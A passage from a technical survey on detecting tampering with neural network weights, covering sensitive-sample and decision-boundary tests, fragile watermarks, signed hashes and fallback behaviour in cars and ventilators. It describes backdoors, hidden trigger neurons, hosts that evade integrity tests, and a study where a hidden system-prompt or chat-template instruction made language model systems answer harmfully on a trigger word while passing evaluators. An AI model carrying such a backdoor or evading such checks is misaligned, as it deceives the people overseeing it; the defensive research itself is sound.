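A limit ε on the norm of the weight change can protect an individual decision. At (1, 0.3), the hidden values are 1.6 and 2.7 and the score is 0.5. If only the outgoing weights change, the score can fall by at most ε·√(1.6² + 2.7²), or about 3.14·ε, so the car still brakes as long as ε is below 0.159. At (1, 0.21), where the score is 0.05, ε must be below 0.016. The largest safe ε shrinks towards zero as the input approaches the threshold, so no limit that permits any change can protect every decision.

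Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates constrain how the weights change but not how the network behaves, and they recommend testing behaviour separately. A regulator could still use a reliable certificate to rule out a wholesale replacement of the network. A manufacturer that holds both versions doesn't need a certificate, because it can subtract one set of weights from the other and see every difference. In either case, someone still has to show that the device runs the weights that the new commitment covers, which requires attestation or a proof of each output.

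## Can tampering be detected from a network's outputs alone?

Suppose a hospital pays a cloud company to run its approved eye-scan network, and the company offers neither hardware attestation nor proofs of its calculations. The hospital can't read the weights on the company's servers, so it can only send images and look at the answers.

Asking the company for a hash doesn't help, because a dishonest provider can keep the original file, hand it over on request and serve customers from a different network (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018, *VerIDeep*). Ordinary test images also reveal little, because a saboteur tries to leave the answers to them unchanged and a well-made compressed network rarely changes them. The hospital therefore needs inputs whose outputs change when the weights change even slightly.

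### Sensitive samples

He and colleagues call such inputs sensitive samples. Let W be the list of weights and fᵢ(W, x) the network's i-th output for an input x. If someone adds a small change Δ to the weights, this output changes by about

fᵢ(W + Δ, x) − fᵢ(W, x) ≈ gᵢ(x)·Δ

Here gᵢ(x) is the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. The owner doesn't know Δ in advance, so the method looks for an input whose gradients are large overall:

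S(x) = |g₁(x)|² + |g₂(x)|² + …

The braking network has one output, the score, and six weights. At (1, 1), the score changes at rates of 2, 2, −1 and −1 with the four incoming weights, and at rates of 3 and 2 with the two outgoing ones. S, the sum of the squares of these rates, is therefore 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 4 = 23. At (1, 0) it is 15, so (1, 1) is the more sensitive input.

Doubling both readings would quadruple S, so the search needs limits. He and colleagues start from a natural image, change the pixels in small steps that increase S, and clip values to the permitted range of 0 to 255. They stop if the image starts to look unusual, because the host should not be able to tell it from a customer's query. On one set of face photographs, the search brightened the images until many pixels reached the maximum.

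If a neuron outputs zero for a test input, that test can't detect changes to the weights leading out of it. For (0, 1), the braking network's second hidden neuron outputs zero. Someone could change its outgoing weight from −1 to −5, and the score for this input would still be 4, even though the car would no longer brake at (1, 1).

He and colleagues therefore generate 100 sensitive samples and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. They first pick the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most new ones. In a face-recognition network, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. A small change confined to the weights leading out of the other 800 could still go undetected.

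The table shows how often at least one test image received a different top label after an alteration.

| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in a face-recognition network | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
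| Weights reduced from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Testing with two ordinary images detected the first kind of stop-sign attack in only 10.6% of cases. When the host returned the top three labels instead of one, testing with a single sensitive sample detected every alteration in the table.

These percentages are averages over many selections of test images, and each row covers one kind of attack on one network, so they are little guide to how the method would fare against a new kind of attack. He and colleagues calculated S only for the weights of the last layer, on the grounds that every attack known at the time changed that layer. However, someone who flips bits in memory can change any layer. Such a change may still show in the outputs, because it alters the numbers that reach the last layer, but the search did not optimise for it.

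### Inputs near a decision boundary

If the host returns only a decision, a test input with a high S can still miss tampering. Lowering the braking network's first weight from 1 to 0.97 reduces the score by 0.06 at both (1, 1) and (1, 0.21). At (1, 1), the score falls from 4 to 3.94 and the car still brakes, but at (1, 0.21) it falls from 0.05 to −0.01 and the car drives on. The second input has a lower S, 15, but is the better test because it lies close to the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes.

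Le Merrer and Trédan designed *TamperNN* for hosts that return only the top label. They compared four sources of test images for three classifiers of handwritten digits:

- ordinary test images
- random patterns of black and white pixels
- test images whose label changes when the researchers add a little random noise to the weights
- test images that they pushed just across a boundary with the smallest change that worked

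Fewer than 2% of the ordinary images changed label after pruning, quantisation, fine-tuning or ownership watermarking. The images pushed across a boundary revealed these changes best on average. In the network where they worked best, 79% changed label after pruning and 86% after watermarking. The random patterns came second overall, though creating them requires no knowledge of the network. Training constrains a network's answers only on realistic images, so boundaries elsewhere can move.

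If each test image has a probability p of changing label, and the images respond independently, the number needed to detect an alteration with probability c is

s = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

If each test image has a 50% chance of exposing tampering, 7 images are enough to detect it with 99% probability. If the chance is 1%, it takes 459 images. In one digit classifier, a backdoor changed the label of about 46% of random patterns and about 5% of ordinary images. Testing ten random patterns would detect that backdoor 99.8% of the time, compared with 42% for ten ordinary images.

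Very small alterations went undetected. When Le Merrer and Trédan pruned one classifier so lightly that its accuracy fell by 0.02%, none of the 100 test images changed label. Slightly lighter pruning did not change the accuracy on 10,000 ordinary images.

### Placing a pair of inputs around the boundary

Testing a single input near a boundary detects movement of the boundary in one direction only. If someone raises the braking network's first weight from 1 to 1.03, the score at (1, 0.21) rises to 0.11, and the car brakes as before. At (1, 0.19), the approved network has a score of −0.05 and the car drives on, while the altered network has a score of 0.01 and the car brakes. Testing both inputs detects movement in either direction.

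Several designs led up to this idea. The survey by Gao and colleagues describes AID, a 2021 method that combines the two earlier aims by using test images that lie close to a decision boundary and activate many neurons. PublicCheck, from 2023, uses a generative network to produce images near the boundary and keeps those that look alike but receive different labels. Creating its tests requires only query access, so a broker or customer can create them without seeing the weights.

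*Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation* (Yin, Yin and Zhang, 2022) describes a method that also needs only query access. A generator is trained to produce images that the classifier assigns to several classes with nearly equal probability. Detection depended heavily on the weight given to this aim in training. At the lowest weight, fine-tuning the classifier's last layer changed none of its answers to these images. When the weight was 200 times higher, only 43% of a ResNet-18 classifier's answers still matched the originals on average.

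Nearly equal probabilities become harder to achieve as the number of classes grows. In *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem with a secret layer that combines all the class scores into two. They search for an input where these two scores are almost tied and the network's outputs are large, then adjust it in tiny steps until the answer changes. The last input before the change and the first one after it form a pair. The secret layer needs the scores for every class, so the method as described would not work with a host that returns only the top label.

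The researchers trained backdoors into three image classifiers, using a small learning rate so that the weights changed little. The table gives the share of images, or pairs of images, that revealed the backdoor.

| Network's task | Ordinary image | AID, one image | AID, two random images | Pair around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of object | 0.9% | 61.6% | 85.4% | 99.6% |
| 43 traffic signs | 0% | 47.8% | 74.9% | 92.6% |
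| 102 kinds of flower | 3.2% | 29.3% | 48.5% | 99.2% |

The AID figures come from a competitor's rerun of the method, but on this evidence, pairs of inputs around the decision boundary detect backdoors of this kind far more often than AID does. The comparison does not include the 2018 sensitive-sample method.

The newer method did not outperform the older ones in every test. After the gentlest fine-tuning of the traffic-sign network, its pairs detected the change 51.4% of the time, compared with 75.6% for two random AID images. For quantisation, Gao and colleagues report that their pairs had no significant advantage over random pairs from the older methods. They suspect that random pairs benefit from containing two unrelated images, while the two images in their own pairs are nearly identical.

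### A different signature for each user

The methods so far leave the network as it is and search for revealing inputs. Lao, Zhao and colleagues, in *DeepAuth*, instead give each customer's copy its own pattern of answers, as mentioned earlier. Their procedure has three main steps:

1. Take a natural image and change it gradually until the network gives it a wrong label. Keep only images that needed a large change, since these are unlike anything a customer would normally submit.
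2. Save three successive versions: the last one with the original label, the first one with the wrong label, and the next one after that.
3. Retrain the network briefly so that the middle version gets the original label again, while the other two keep theirs.

Each image in the signature lies close to the network's decision boundary, because the boundary moves past one image and stops before the next. A small change to the network can therefore change its answer for that image. A signature contains ten such images, and a trusted server stores the expected answers for each customer.

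Lao and colleagues made 1,024 copies of each of two classifiers in this way, and the copies gave nearly all the intended answers. They then simulated 1,000 backdoor attacks. All ten answers were unchanged after 2% of the attacks on the digit classifier and after none of those on the classifier of small photographs. Five rounds of fine-tuning also erased the signature of a much larger classifier with a thousand classes.

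The drawback for safety-critical work is that every customer gets a different network. The photograph classifier's accuracy changed by less than 0.1% because most gains and losses cancelled out, but 2.1% to 2.4% of ordinary images received a different label. A manufacturer with a thousand hospital customers would have to test and approve a thousand versions, or show that none of the changed answers matters.

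### Tolerating compression

A test input that detects the slightest change also raises an alarm when an engineer compresses the network. The semi-fragile method of Yuan and colleagues, described earlier, tries to avoid this by balancing two aims. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, it adjusts an input X to minimise

loss = L(F(X), T) + α·|S(X) − S(M)|

F(X) is the network's output for X, T is a chosen label, S gives the scores for all classes, and M is a natural image with label T. The first term moves X towards the boundary of class T, and the second makes the network respond to X as it does to M. A larger α makes the test more tolerant.

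One can imitate this in the braking network by moving the test input away from the boundary, from (1, 0.21) to (1, 0.3). The approved network brakes when x₂ exceeds 0.2 times x₁, and earlier examples moved this threshold by different amounts.

| Altered network | Threshold | Test at (1, 0.21) | Test at (1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.203 | Pass | Pass |
| 4-bit weights | 0.25 | Alarm | Pass |
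| First outgoing weight lowered to 1.5 | 0.375 | Alarm | Alarm |
| Smallest first-layer weights pruned | 0.75 | Alarm | Alarm |

The second test accepts both quantised networks and rejects the sabotaged one. But it would also accept sabotage that moved the threshold to 0.29, which is worse than either form of quantisation. The test measures only how far the boundary has moved at one place, so it cannot show why it moved. A backdoor that hardly moves the boundaries near the test inputs would also pass.

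### Hosts that recognise the test

A dishonest host can cheat by using the original network to answer anything that looks like a test and the altered one to answer everything else. He et al. include dishonest providers in their threat model but exclude the integrity of the calculation, which they leave to secure hardware. Their method therefore covers a provider who secretly swaps the file, but not one who also chooses which network answers each query.

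Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, say that earlier methods of the same type produced noise-like test images that a host can easily detect and filter out. Their method starts from training images instead and changes them so little that a person would hardly notice.

Natural-looking images don't solve the problem, because a boundary test also gives itself away in the network's own output. By design, its top two classes are almost tied. Suppose a compressed network costs a quarter as much to run as the original, and 2% of all queries end in a near-tie. A host that reruns only those 2% on the original spends 27% of the honest cost and passes nearly every boundary test. (These figures are illustrative.)

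Reusing test images makes them even easier for an attacker to recognize. In DeepAuth, a server sends the secret images to the machine it is testing, so whoever controls that machine sees them. The paper assumes that the attacker doesn't know these images, but this holds only until their first use. The owner should use each image only once and therefore needs a large supply.

A customer with its own copy of the approved network doesn't need special test images. The hospital can log every scan it sends and every answer it receives, then run a random sample of the scans through its own copy. The host can't treat the sampled queries differently, because the hospital chooses them only after the host has answered. This audit only finds alterations that affect real queries, and it may find them after a doctor has used a wrong answer. The hospital also needs enough local computing power to process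 the sample, but not its full workload.

### False alarms from rounding

He et al. claim that their method never raises a false alarm because neural networks are deterministic. Le Merrer and Trédan make the same point but state determinism as an assumption. This assumption holds if the same software runs on the same hardware in the same way, but a cloud provider may use several kinds of chip, which can round differently.

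Tiny rounding differences can change a network's answer when an input is very close to a decision boundary. At (1, 0.2001), the approved braking network has a score of 0.0005, so the car brakes. On a chip that rounds every intermediate result to a 16-bit floating-point number, both 2·h₁ and h₂ become 2.80078. The score is then exactly 0, and the car drives on, even though the weights are unchanged.

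The risk of a false alarm from rounding grows with the number of test inputs. If rounding has a 0.1% chance of changing the answer to each input, a check with 100 inputs raises a false alarm about 10% of the time. The owner can reduce this risk by running the candidate inputs on every approved type of chip and discarding any whose answers differ. However, this removes the inputs closest to the decision boundary, so the check can no longer detect the smallest changes.

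The other option is to accept some wrong answers, but this can let more tampered networks pass. When Lao and colleagues allowed up to 30% of a signature's answers to be wrong, the share of backdoored digit classifiers that passed rose from 2% to 23.9%. For the photograph classifier, it stayed at zero.

### How many queries does it take to find a backdoor?

Suppose a backdoor changes the answer for a fraction r of random inputs. The chance that n independent queries all miss it is (1 − r)^n. To reduce this chance to 5%, the checker needs

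n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

queries. If r is 0.0001, that is about 30,000. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces this many in 17 minutes, although successive images are too similar to count as independent. Computing power is therefore no obstacle at this rate.

Real triggers can be far rarer. If a backdoor responds only when nine specific pixels of a grey image each have one exact value out of 256, r is about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. At a million random queries per second, the search would take around 450 million years. Many triggers work even when the input matches them only loosely, as the oncoming rider in *BadDreamer* did, and those are easier to find.

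This is consistent with the high detection rates for sensitive samples, because those tests detect a side effect of the backdoor rather than its trigger. Training a backdoor into a network usually changes many weights slightly, which moves decision boundaries throughout the input space, including near the test images.

An attacker who avoids the side effect also avoids the tests. Suppose someone adds a third hidden neuron to the braking network:

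h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − 10)

with an outgoing weight of −100. For every input with x₁ up to 10, the new neuron outputs zero and the score is exactly as approved. At (12, 12), the score falls from 48 to −152 and the car drives on. No test input with x₁ up to 10 can reveal this, however close to a boundary it lies. *ShadowLogic* demonstrated hidden behaviour of this kind in the computation graphs of real networks. A check of the file would find the extra neuron immediately.

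### Language models behind an interface

Tampering is harder to detect from the outputs of a language model than from those of an image classifier. Providers usually set language models to generate text partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The answer also depends on what the provider adds to the model, which may include a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), documents, tools and software that edits the reply.

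*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether evaluators notice when someone changes one part of an AI system. The researchers altered the model, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieved documents, the supporting software or the final editing step, one at a time. Evaluators of increasing strength then scored the answers. The study included 7,560 examples.

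| Evaluator | Accepted, unaltered system | Accepted, altered systems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger evaluators are worse at detecting tampering, because each stronger evaluator accepts the altered systems more often. But both models also accept the unaltered system more often than the fixed rules do. Measured by the difference between the two acceptance rates, Qwen3-8B did slightly better than the rules and only GPT-5-nano did worse. Neither model is close to the strongest available today, so the comparison provides little evidence about what the best models would detect.

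The result is less surprising given that the evaluators rated whether answers were good, and most of the alterations left most answers good. The researchers also asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering. It flagged 54.0% of the answers from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from the system with an altered prompt, so its flags did not help distinguish the two.

Replacing a model with a much weaker one was partly detectable. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model replaced a 7-billion-parameter one, only 38.3% of its answers passed the strictest rules. But replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, raised the score under the standard rules from 92.8% to 100%, so a customer who watches only for falling scores would miss that substitution.

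In the most serious test, a hidden instruction in the system prompt took effect when a trigger word appeared. On ordinary tasks, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system made the same decisions as the unaltered one. On 58 requests with the trigger, 81% of its answers were harmful. The rate was 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which followed the hidden instruction more reliably.

Su and colleagues also prove a limit on such tests. Let ε measure how much the altered system's answers differ from the approved ones, averaged over the questions a tester might draw. It is 0 if both systems give every answer with the same probability, and 1 if they never give the same answer. An evaluator that sees the answers to N random questions raises the alarm more often for the altered system than for the approved one, but the difference in probability is at most

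N·ε

With an ε of 0.0001 and 1,000 questions, this difference can't exceed 10 percentage points, however capable the tester is. If ε is zero, no number of questions helps. But with an ε of 0.05, about 3,000 questions are enough to be right 95% of the time, provided that the tester knows which answers to count.

The limit applies to questions drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Su and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover a tester who deliberately picks revealing questions, as with sensitive samples. They also take ε to be zero for the hidden instruction because all the decisions on ordinary tasks matched. With 120 tasks, a perfect match is still consistent with different decisions on up to about 2.5% of similar tasks.

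As a remedy, the researchers propose publishing a hash of each component with a system's test scores. Comparing these hashes revealed every change to a listed component and identified which one had changed. The researchers then moved the hidden instruction into an unlisted component, the chat template, which formats a conversation before the model reads it. All the hashes still matched, but 86.2% of the answers to requests with the trigger were harmful.

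For a customer who distrusts the host, the list also has the weakness that *VerIDeep* identified in 2018, because the host reports the hashes and could forge them. Su and colleagues say their study doesn't cover forged lists, and they suggest hardware attestation as a stronger version of this approach.

Researchers have also recently tried to identify the model from its style. Su and colleagues tested a method based on LLMmap, published in 2025, which asks a model revealing questions. With 40 questions, it identified which of three models was answering in 76.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two of the models gave exactly the same answer to 37.5% of the questions, even though one was more than four times the size of the other. A method of this kind also can't detect an altered system prompt if the model stays the same.

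Cai and colleagues looked for substituted models behind commercial interfaces in 2025. According to Su and colleagues' summary of the study, statistical tests on the answers needed many queries and missed subtle substitutions. Cai and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments instead, but these would need the provider's cooperation and leave the customer exposed to physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

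## What is gained by storing the check inside the weights?

A device that can read its own weights can compare them with a reference, without test queries. A white-box fragile watermark hides this reference in the weights, usually in digits too small to affect the network's answers much. Some designs also hide enough information to repair damaged weights without a backup.

Hiding a hash in the data it covers changes the data, so the hash no longer matches. A designer can avoid this by either leaving the digits that store it out of the hash calculation or making the hidden hash removable.

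### A removable hash

In *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, Guan, Feng and colleagues (2021) make the watermark removable. They hash the whole network with SHA-256 and hide the 256-bit result in a convolutional layer. The checker reads the hidden hash, restores the original weights, hashes the restored network and compares the two hashes.

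The hiding method, histogram shifting, comes from digital photographs. Pixels are whole numbers, whereas weights are floating-point numbers, as *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) points out. Guan and colleagues therefore take two digits from each weight and treat them as a pixel. For the weight 0.5123, the second and third significant digits form the number 12, and adding 128 gives 140. Suppose six weights give these values:

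140, 141, 140, 142, 140, 139

The most common value is 140, and 143 does not occur. To hide the bits 1, 0, 1, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Raise every value between 140 and 143 by one, so that 141 becomes 142 and 142 becomes 143. No weight now has the value 141.
2. Go through the 140s in order. Raise a 140 to 141 to store a 1, and leave it alone to store a 0.

The result is

141, 142, 140, 143, 141, 139

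The checker reads each 141 as a 1 and each 140 as a 0, then subtracts one from every value between 141 and 143 inclusive. This restores the original list, and the first weight goes from its marked value of 0.5133 back to 0.5123.

Guan and colleagues recovered the original weights without error in all five image classifiers they tested. A single layer of the larger classifiers could hold 88,474 bits, far more than a hash needs. The check covers the whole network but can't locate or undo a change.

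If the device restores the weights before running the network, the mark does not reduce accuracy. However, the running copy no longer contains the hash, so to recheck its memory, the device must keep the hash somewhere else.

### Marks in wavelet coefficients

*DeepiSign* puts a separate mark in each layer, so a failed check shows which layer was altered. It first applies a wavelet transform, which converts a list of numbers into coarse averages and fine differences. The simplest wavelet turns the weights 0.4121 and 0.3107 into their average, 0.3614, and half their difference, 0.0507. The method treats 0.0507 as the integer 507, which ends in 11 in binary. To hide the bits 10, it replaces the 11 with 10, which gives 506, or 0.0506. Converting back gives 0.4120 and 0.3108, so each weight changes by only 0.0001.

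DeepiSign uses a more elaborate wavelet that produces 32 bands of coefficients. It leaves the 16 coarser bands unchanged and hides two bits in each coefficient it selects from the others. A secret list of 256 random values determines where the bits go. Each layer holds about one kilobyte of hidden data, made up of a text describing the layer and a hash of that text. In tests, retraining the networks, with or without a backdoor, corrupted 46% to 71% of the hidden bits, and the check detected every attack.

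The hash covers the text, not the weights, so the mark only reveals changes that disturb the hidden bits. Adding 0.1 to both weights in the example raises their average but leaves their difference at 0.0506, so the mark stays intact. An attacker can alter the 16 coarser bands this way without knowing the secret positions.

A small edit could also leave the mark unchanged by chance, since each wavelet coefficient depends only on nearby weights. The mark occupies 4,096 coefficients per layer, while one ResNet-18 layer in the paper has about 1.18 million weights. Retraining shifts nearly every weight, so the retraining tests could not reveal this weakness.

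*DeepiSign-G* (2024), from the same research group, uses the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which spreads a change in one weight across all the coefficients in its block. It uses a secret key to assign weights to blocks at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to find changes that leave the mark intact.

### Marking blocks of weights

*NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) describes a mark for safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. The method divides the weights into blocks and marks each one, so the checker can tell which blocks have changed. It uses the Karhunen–Loève transform, which multiplies the numbers in a block by fixed multipliers and adds the products. An earlier version for images, *Fragile watermarking using Karhunen–Loève transform* (Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu, 2015), derived the multipliers from a secret picture. It adjusted the image's pixels until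 the sums contained a secret message, using a genetic algorithm (a search that combines and mutates candidate solutions) to correct rounding errors.

A simplified version for the braking network shows how a block check can fail. In 8-bit form, the weights in the network's first layer are 42, 85, 127 and −42 steps. Suppose the secret multipliers are 3, 5, 2 and 7, and the sum of the products must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The sum is 126 + 425 + 254 − 294 = 511, which leaves 3. Lowering 85 to 84 reduces the sum to 506, which leaves 2, so the block now carries the mark.

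If someone changes 127 to 100, the sum falls to 452, the remainder is 0 and the check fails. If someone instead changes −42 to 42, the sum rises to 1,094 but the remainder is still 2, so the check passes even though the car now brakes only when x₂ exceeds about a third of x₁.

A mark of k bits misses about one in 2^k random changes, so this two-bit mark misses about a quarter of them. Smaller blocks locate damage more precisely but have room for fewer bits. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) say in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* that NeuNAC misses some alterations and makes the network perform worse, but they propose a competing method and give no figures for either claim.

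### Storing repair data in the weights

To repair a weight, a device needs a second copy of at least its most important bits. In *DNN self-embedding watermarking*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2022) adapted a technique from image protection that keeps recovery data inside the file it protects. They store this data in the last 12 bits of each 32-bit weight. According to Gao and colleagues, the method detects all tampering, identifies the affected block and restores part of the network's performance.

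The method that Gao and colleagues propose themselves, the self-mutual check, locates damage to a single weight. It scrambles the order of the weights in a layer with a secret key and divides the 32 bits of each weight as follows:

- 11 information bits, consisting of the sign, the exponent and the first two bits of the fraction
- 1 adaptive bit, which training can adjust
- 11 mutual-check bits, which combine the information bits of this weight and the preceding one
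- 9 self-check bits, calculated from the 23 bits before them

(The paper's text gives the mutual check eight bits, but its layout only adds up with eleven.)

The mutual check uses XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. With three information bits instead of eleven, suppose weight A has 101, the next weight B has 011, and the key is 100. B then stores

101 ⊕ 011 ⊕ 100 = 010

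If someone overwrites A, the device can recover its information bits from B:

010 ⊕ 011 ⊕ 100 = 101

This fails if B is damaged too. If damage hits a share d of the weights at random, about d² are beyond repair, which is 4% at 20% damage and 25% at 50%. Gao and colleagues damaged only the first layer in their tests, and the three larger networks recovered well when up to 20% of the weights were wrong. In the usual ResNet-50 design, this layer has 9,408 of the network's 25.6 million weights, so the tests provide little evidence about recovery from damage throughout a network.

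Using 20 bits per weight for checks leaves little precision. A weight of exactly 1 can end up anywhere from 1 to just under 1.125, or as high as 1.25 if the adaptive bit is 1. This loss of precision reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.93% to 58.27%. Gao and colleagues then raised it to 74.01% by adjusting the adaptive bits to reduce the network's errors. Their procedure keeps an adjustment if it improves accuracy on the test images, so the final figure is probably somewhat too high. A manufacturer would have to measure accuracy on new images.

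Gao and colleagues claim to detect every modification, and their estimate for random changes to a single weight comes close, with about one in a million escaping detection. But an attacker can choose a change that escapes. They define the self-check as the remainder when the preceding 23 bits are divided by 512, which in binary is the last nine of those bits. All nine belong to the mutual check, so someone who flips only the adaptive bit passes both checks, even though this can change the weight by up to an eighth. The paper permits other hash functions, and a designer should choose one that depends on all 23 bits.

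*GHCW* (2025) approaches repair differently, by compressing the most important information about the network into fewer bits. It reports recovering networks after up to 70% of their parameters were tampered with, compared with at most 50% for earlier methods.

| Design | Where it locates damage | Change in accuracy from embedding | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Nowhere | −0.6 to +0.2 percentage points, or none once restored | None |
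| *DeepiSign* | In a layer | None, to two decimal places | None |
| Botta and colleagues | In a block | Some loss, with no figure from the competitor who reports it | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | In a block | 0 to −0.31 points | Partial |
| Gao and colleagues | In a single weight | +0.08 to +1.14 points after adjustment | Good with up to 20% of the first layer overwritten |

All of these designs except Guan and colleagues' restored network change the weights that the device runs, so the manufacturer has to embed the mark before approval, as with an ownership watermark.

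### Networks with few spare bits

The accuracy figures in the table all come from image classifiers. The table's two repair methods also depend on the many low-order bits of 32-bit weights. A 16-bit floating-point weight has only ten fraction bits, but Zhao and colleagues' method needs 12, and the self-mutual check needs 20 for its checks alone. Networks in cars often use 8-bit weights, which have no fraction bits.

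*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (2019) found a spare bit in many 8-bit weights. In the usual binary code, 42 is 00101010 and −42 is 11010110. In both, the second bit repeats the first, which gives the sign. This is true of every number from −64 to 63, so the second bit of a weight in that range can carry other data. A weight of 85, or 01010101, has no spare bit because its first two bits differ.

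The method trains the network until at least seven of every eight weights are small enough that their second bit only repeats the sign. It then uses that bit in seven of them to store check bits. The chip can correct one flipped bit in each group of eight weights and detect two, as ordinary error-correcting memory does, but without extra storage. When the chip reads one of these small weights, it copies the sign back into the second bit, which requires a small change to its error-correction hardware.

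*SANAI* (2026) extends the idea to language models and adds a secret key. It stores error-correcting bits in layers that tolerate small changes. In three small language models, this took up 3.5 to 4 bits of each weight in those layers. The largest of the three has about half a billion weights, far fewer than the largest language models. SANAI's code uses 88 check bits for every 48 bits it protects, whereas the graphics card in the GPUHammer tests appears to use 8 for every 128. SANAI's code can correct more errors, but it takes up so much space that SANAI protects only some of the weights.

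### Why the mark needs a secret key

An attacker who can create a valid mark can alter a network and then mark it again. With Guan and colleagues' method, the attacker would read and remove the hidden hash, change the weights, then calculate and hide a new hash, so the checker would find two matching hashes.

Guan and colleagues mention encrypting the watermark, but their security argument relies only on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The attacker doesn't need such a pair, because the altered network comes with its own correct hash.

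Gao and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a mark that sets the last bit of every weight to 1. Anyone can edit the weights and then set the last bits to 1 again. Their method therefore uses a secret key, but the XOR calculation protects it poorly. In the example above, someone who knows the order of the weights can calculate the key as 010 ⊕ 101 ⊕ 011 = 100.

The order is also secret, but it comes from a random seed. If the seed has 32 bits, a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible orders. The correct order is easy to recognise because every pair of neighbouring weights then gives the same key. Gao and colleagues suggest making the calculation more complex. A message authentication code for each block, with a key of at least 128 bits, would be safer.

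Sharing a secret key across a fleet of cars has the drawback described earlier for message authentication codes, even if the key is strong. Hiding a digital signature instead of a plain hash avoids this. Common signatures are 512 bits long and would fit easily into the layers that Guan and colleagues marked.

### Does an ordinary hash do the same job?

Once the mark contains a signature, the manufacturer may as well store the signature next to the weights. A signed hash detects every change to the network, including its graph and preprocessing. A hash tree locates the change, and a backup restores the approved weights exactly. For ResNet-50, the hashes of all 12,600 blocks would take up about 400 kilobytes and the backup 103 megabytes. This method works equally well for 8-bit weights and large language models, and the manufacturer doesn't have to change any approved weights to make room for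 the signature.

*DeepiSign* argues that a separate signature can be lost or removed, and that storing many signatures is a burden for a device without secure storage. But a device can reject any network that arrives without a signature, so removing the signature has the same effect as deleting the network, which the attacker could do anyway. Signatures also don't have to be secret, and a thousand 64-byte signatures take only 64 kilobytes. DeepiSign's secret list needs secure storage more than the public key used to verify signatures does, since anyone who reads the list can forge the mark.

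An embedded mark has an advantage over an attached signature if a file-sharing service discards the signature but copies the weights exactly. MPAI describes a related use where the owner embeds a fragile mark, distributes the network to customers and later checks it for changes. The owner can also compare the weights with the original, which reveals more than the mark does.

Another argument for embedded marks is that harmless edits to a file, such as the changed comment in the survey by Gao and colleagues, do not affect them. The 2023 paper on self-mutual checks adds that the hash calculation has to be adapted to different software frameworks. Both objections apply to a hash of the whole file, and the manufacturer can avoid them by hashing the weights alone, in a fixed byte order and number format, as described earlier. Embedded marks tolerate changes to the weights no better than such a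 hash does. Converting 32-bit weights to 16 bits destroys a mark in the low-order bits, and reordering the neurons can prevent the checker from reading a mark.

Storing the check inside the weights allows repair without a connection, which is the strongest argument for it, but a protected backup on the device does too. The backup restores every bit, while the self-mutual check recovers only the information bits and has no copy of the adaptive bit. Deleting the whole file also deletes the embedded repair data. Embedding makes sense mainly for a device with no room for a second copy, and even there a compressed backup may fit.

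Error-correcting bits inside the weights still have one advantage over a backup. They let the chip correct a flipped bit as it reads the weight, before the error affects an answer, whereas a backup helps only after a check has found the error. This is valuable on a chip whose memory has no error correction. Like ordinary error correction, these bits protect mainly against random faults, so the device still has to compare the weights in memory with the signed hash.

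## What should a safety-critical system do when a check fails?

If the weights in memory no longer match the signed hash, the device is not running the approved network. The mismatch doesn't show whether the change is harmful. The change could be a single flipped bit that affects no decision, or sabotage, and the system has to respond before anyone can find out which.

An eye clinic can stop using the network, because its results can wait. A car that shuts down its braking and steering computer on a motorway may be in more danger than one that keeps running a slightly altered network. A ventilator that stops can kill a patient who cannot breathe unaided. If a neural network adjusts the ventilator's pressure, a better response is to switch to a fixed pressure and breathing rate that a doctor set beforehand, and to call the staff. Designers have to choose and test the fallback before release.

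### How much time is there to respond?

The vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 sets the deadline with the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the definition as the minimum time between a fault and a possible hazardous event. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within this interval:

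detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

If a device checks its weights every T seconds and takes R seconds to react, T + R must be shorter than the interval between a fault and the hazard it could cause.

A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 70 metres ahead, the car can travel for 22 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, before it must brake. If someone alters the network just as the pedestrian appears, the system has that long to detect the change and start braking by other means.

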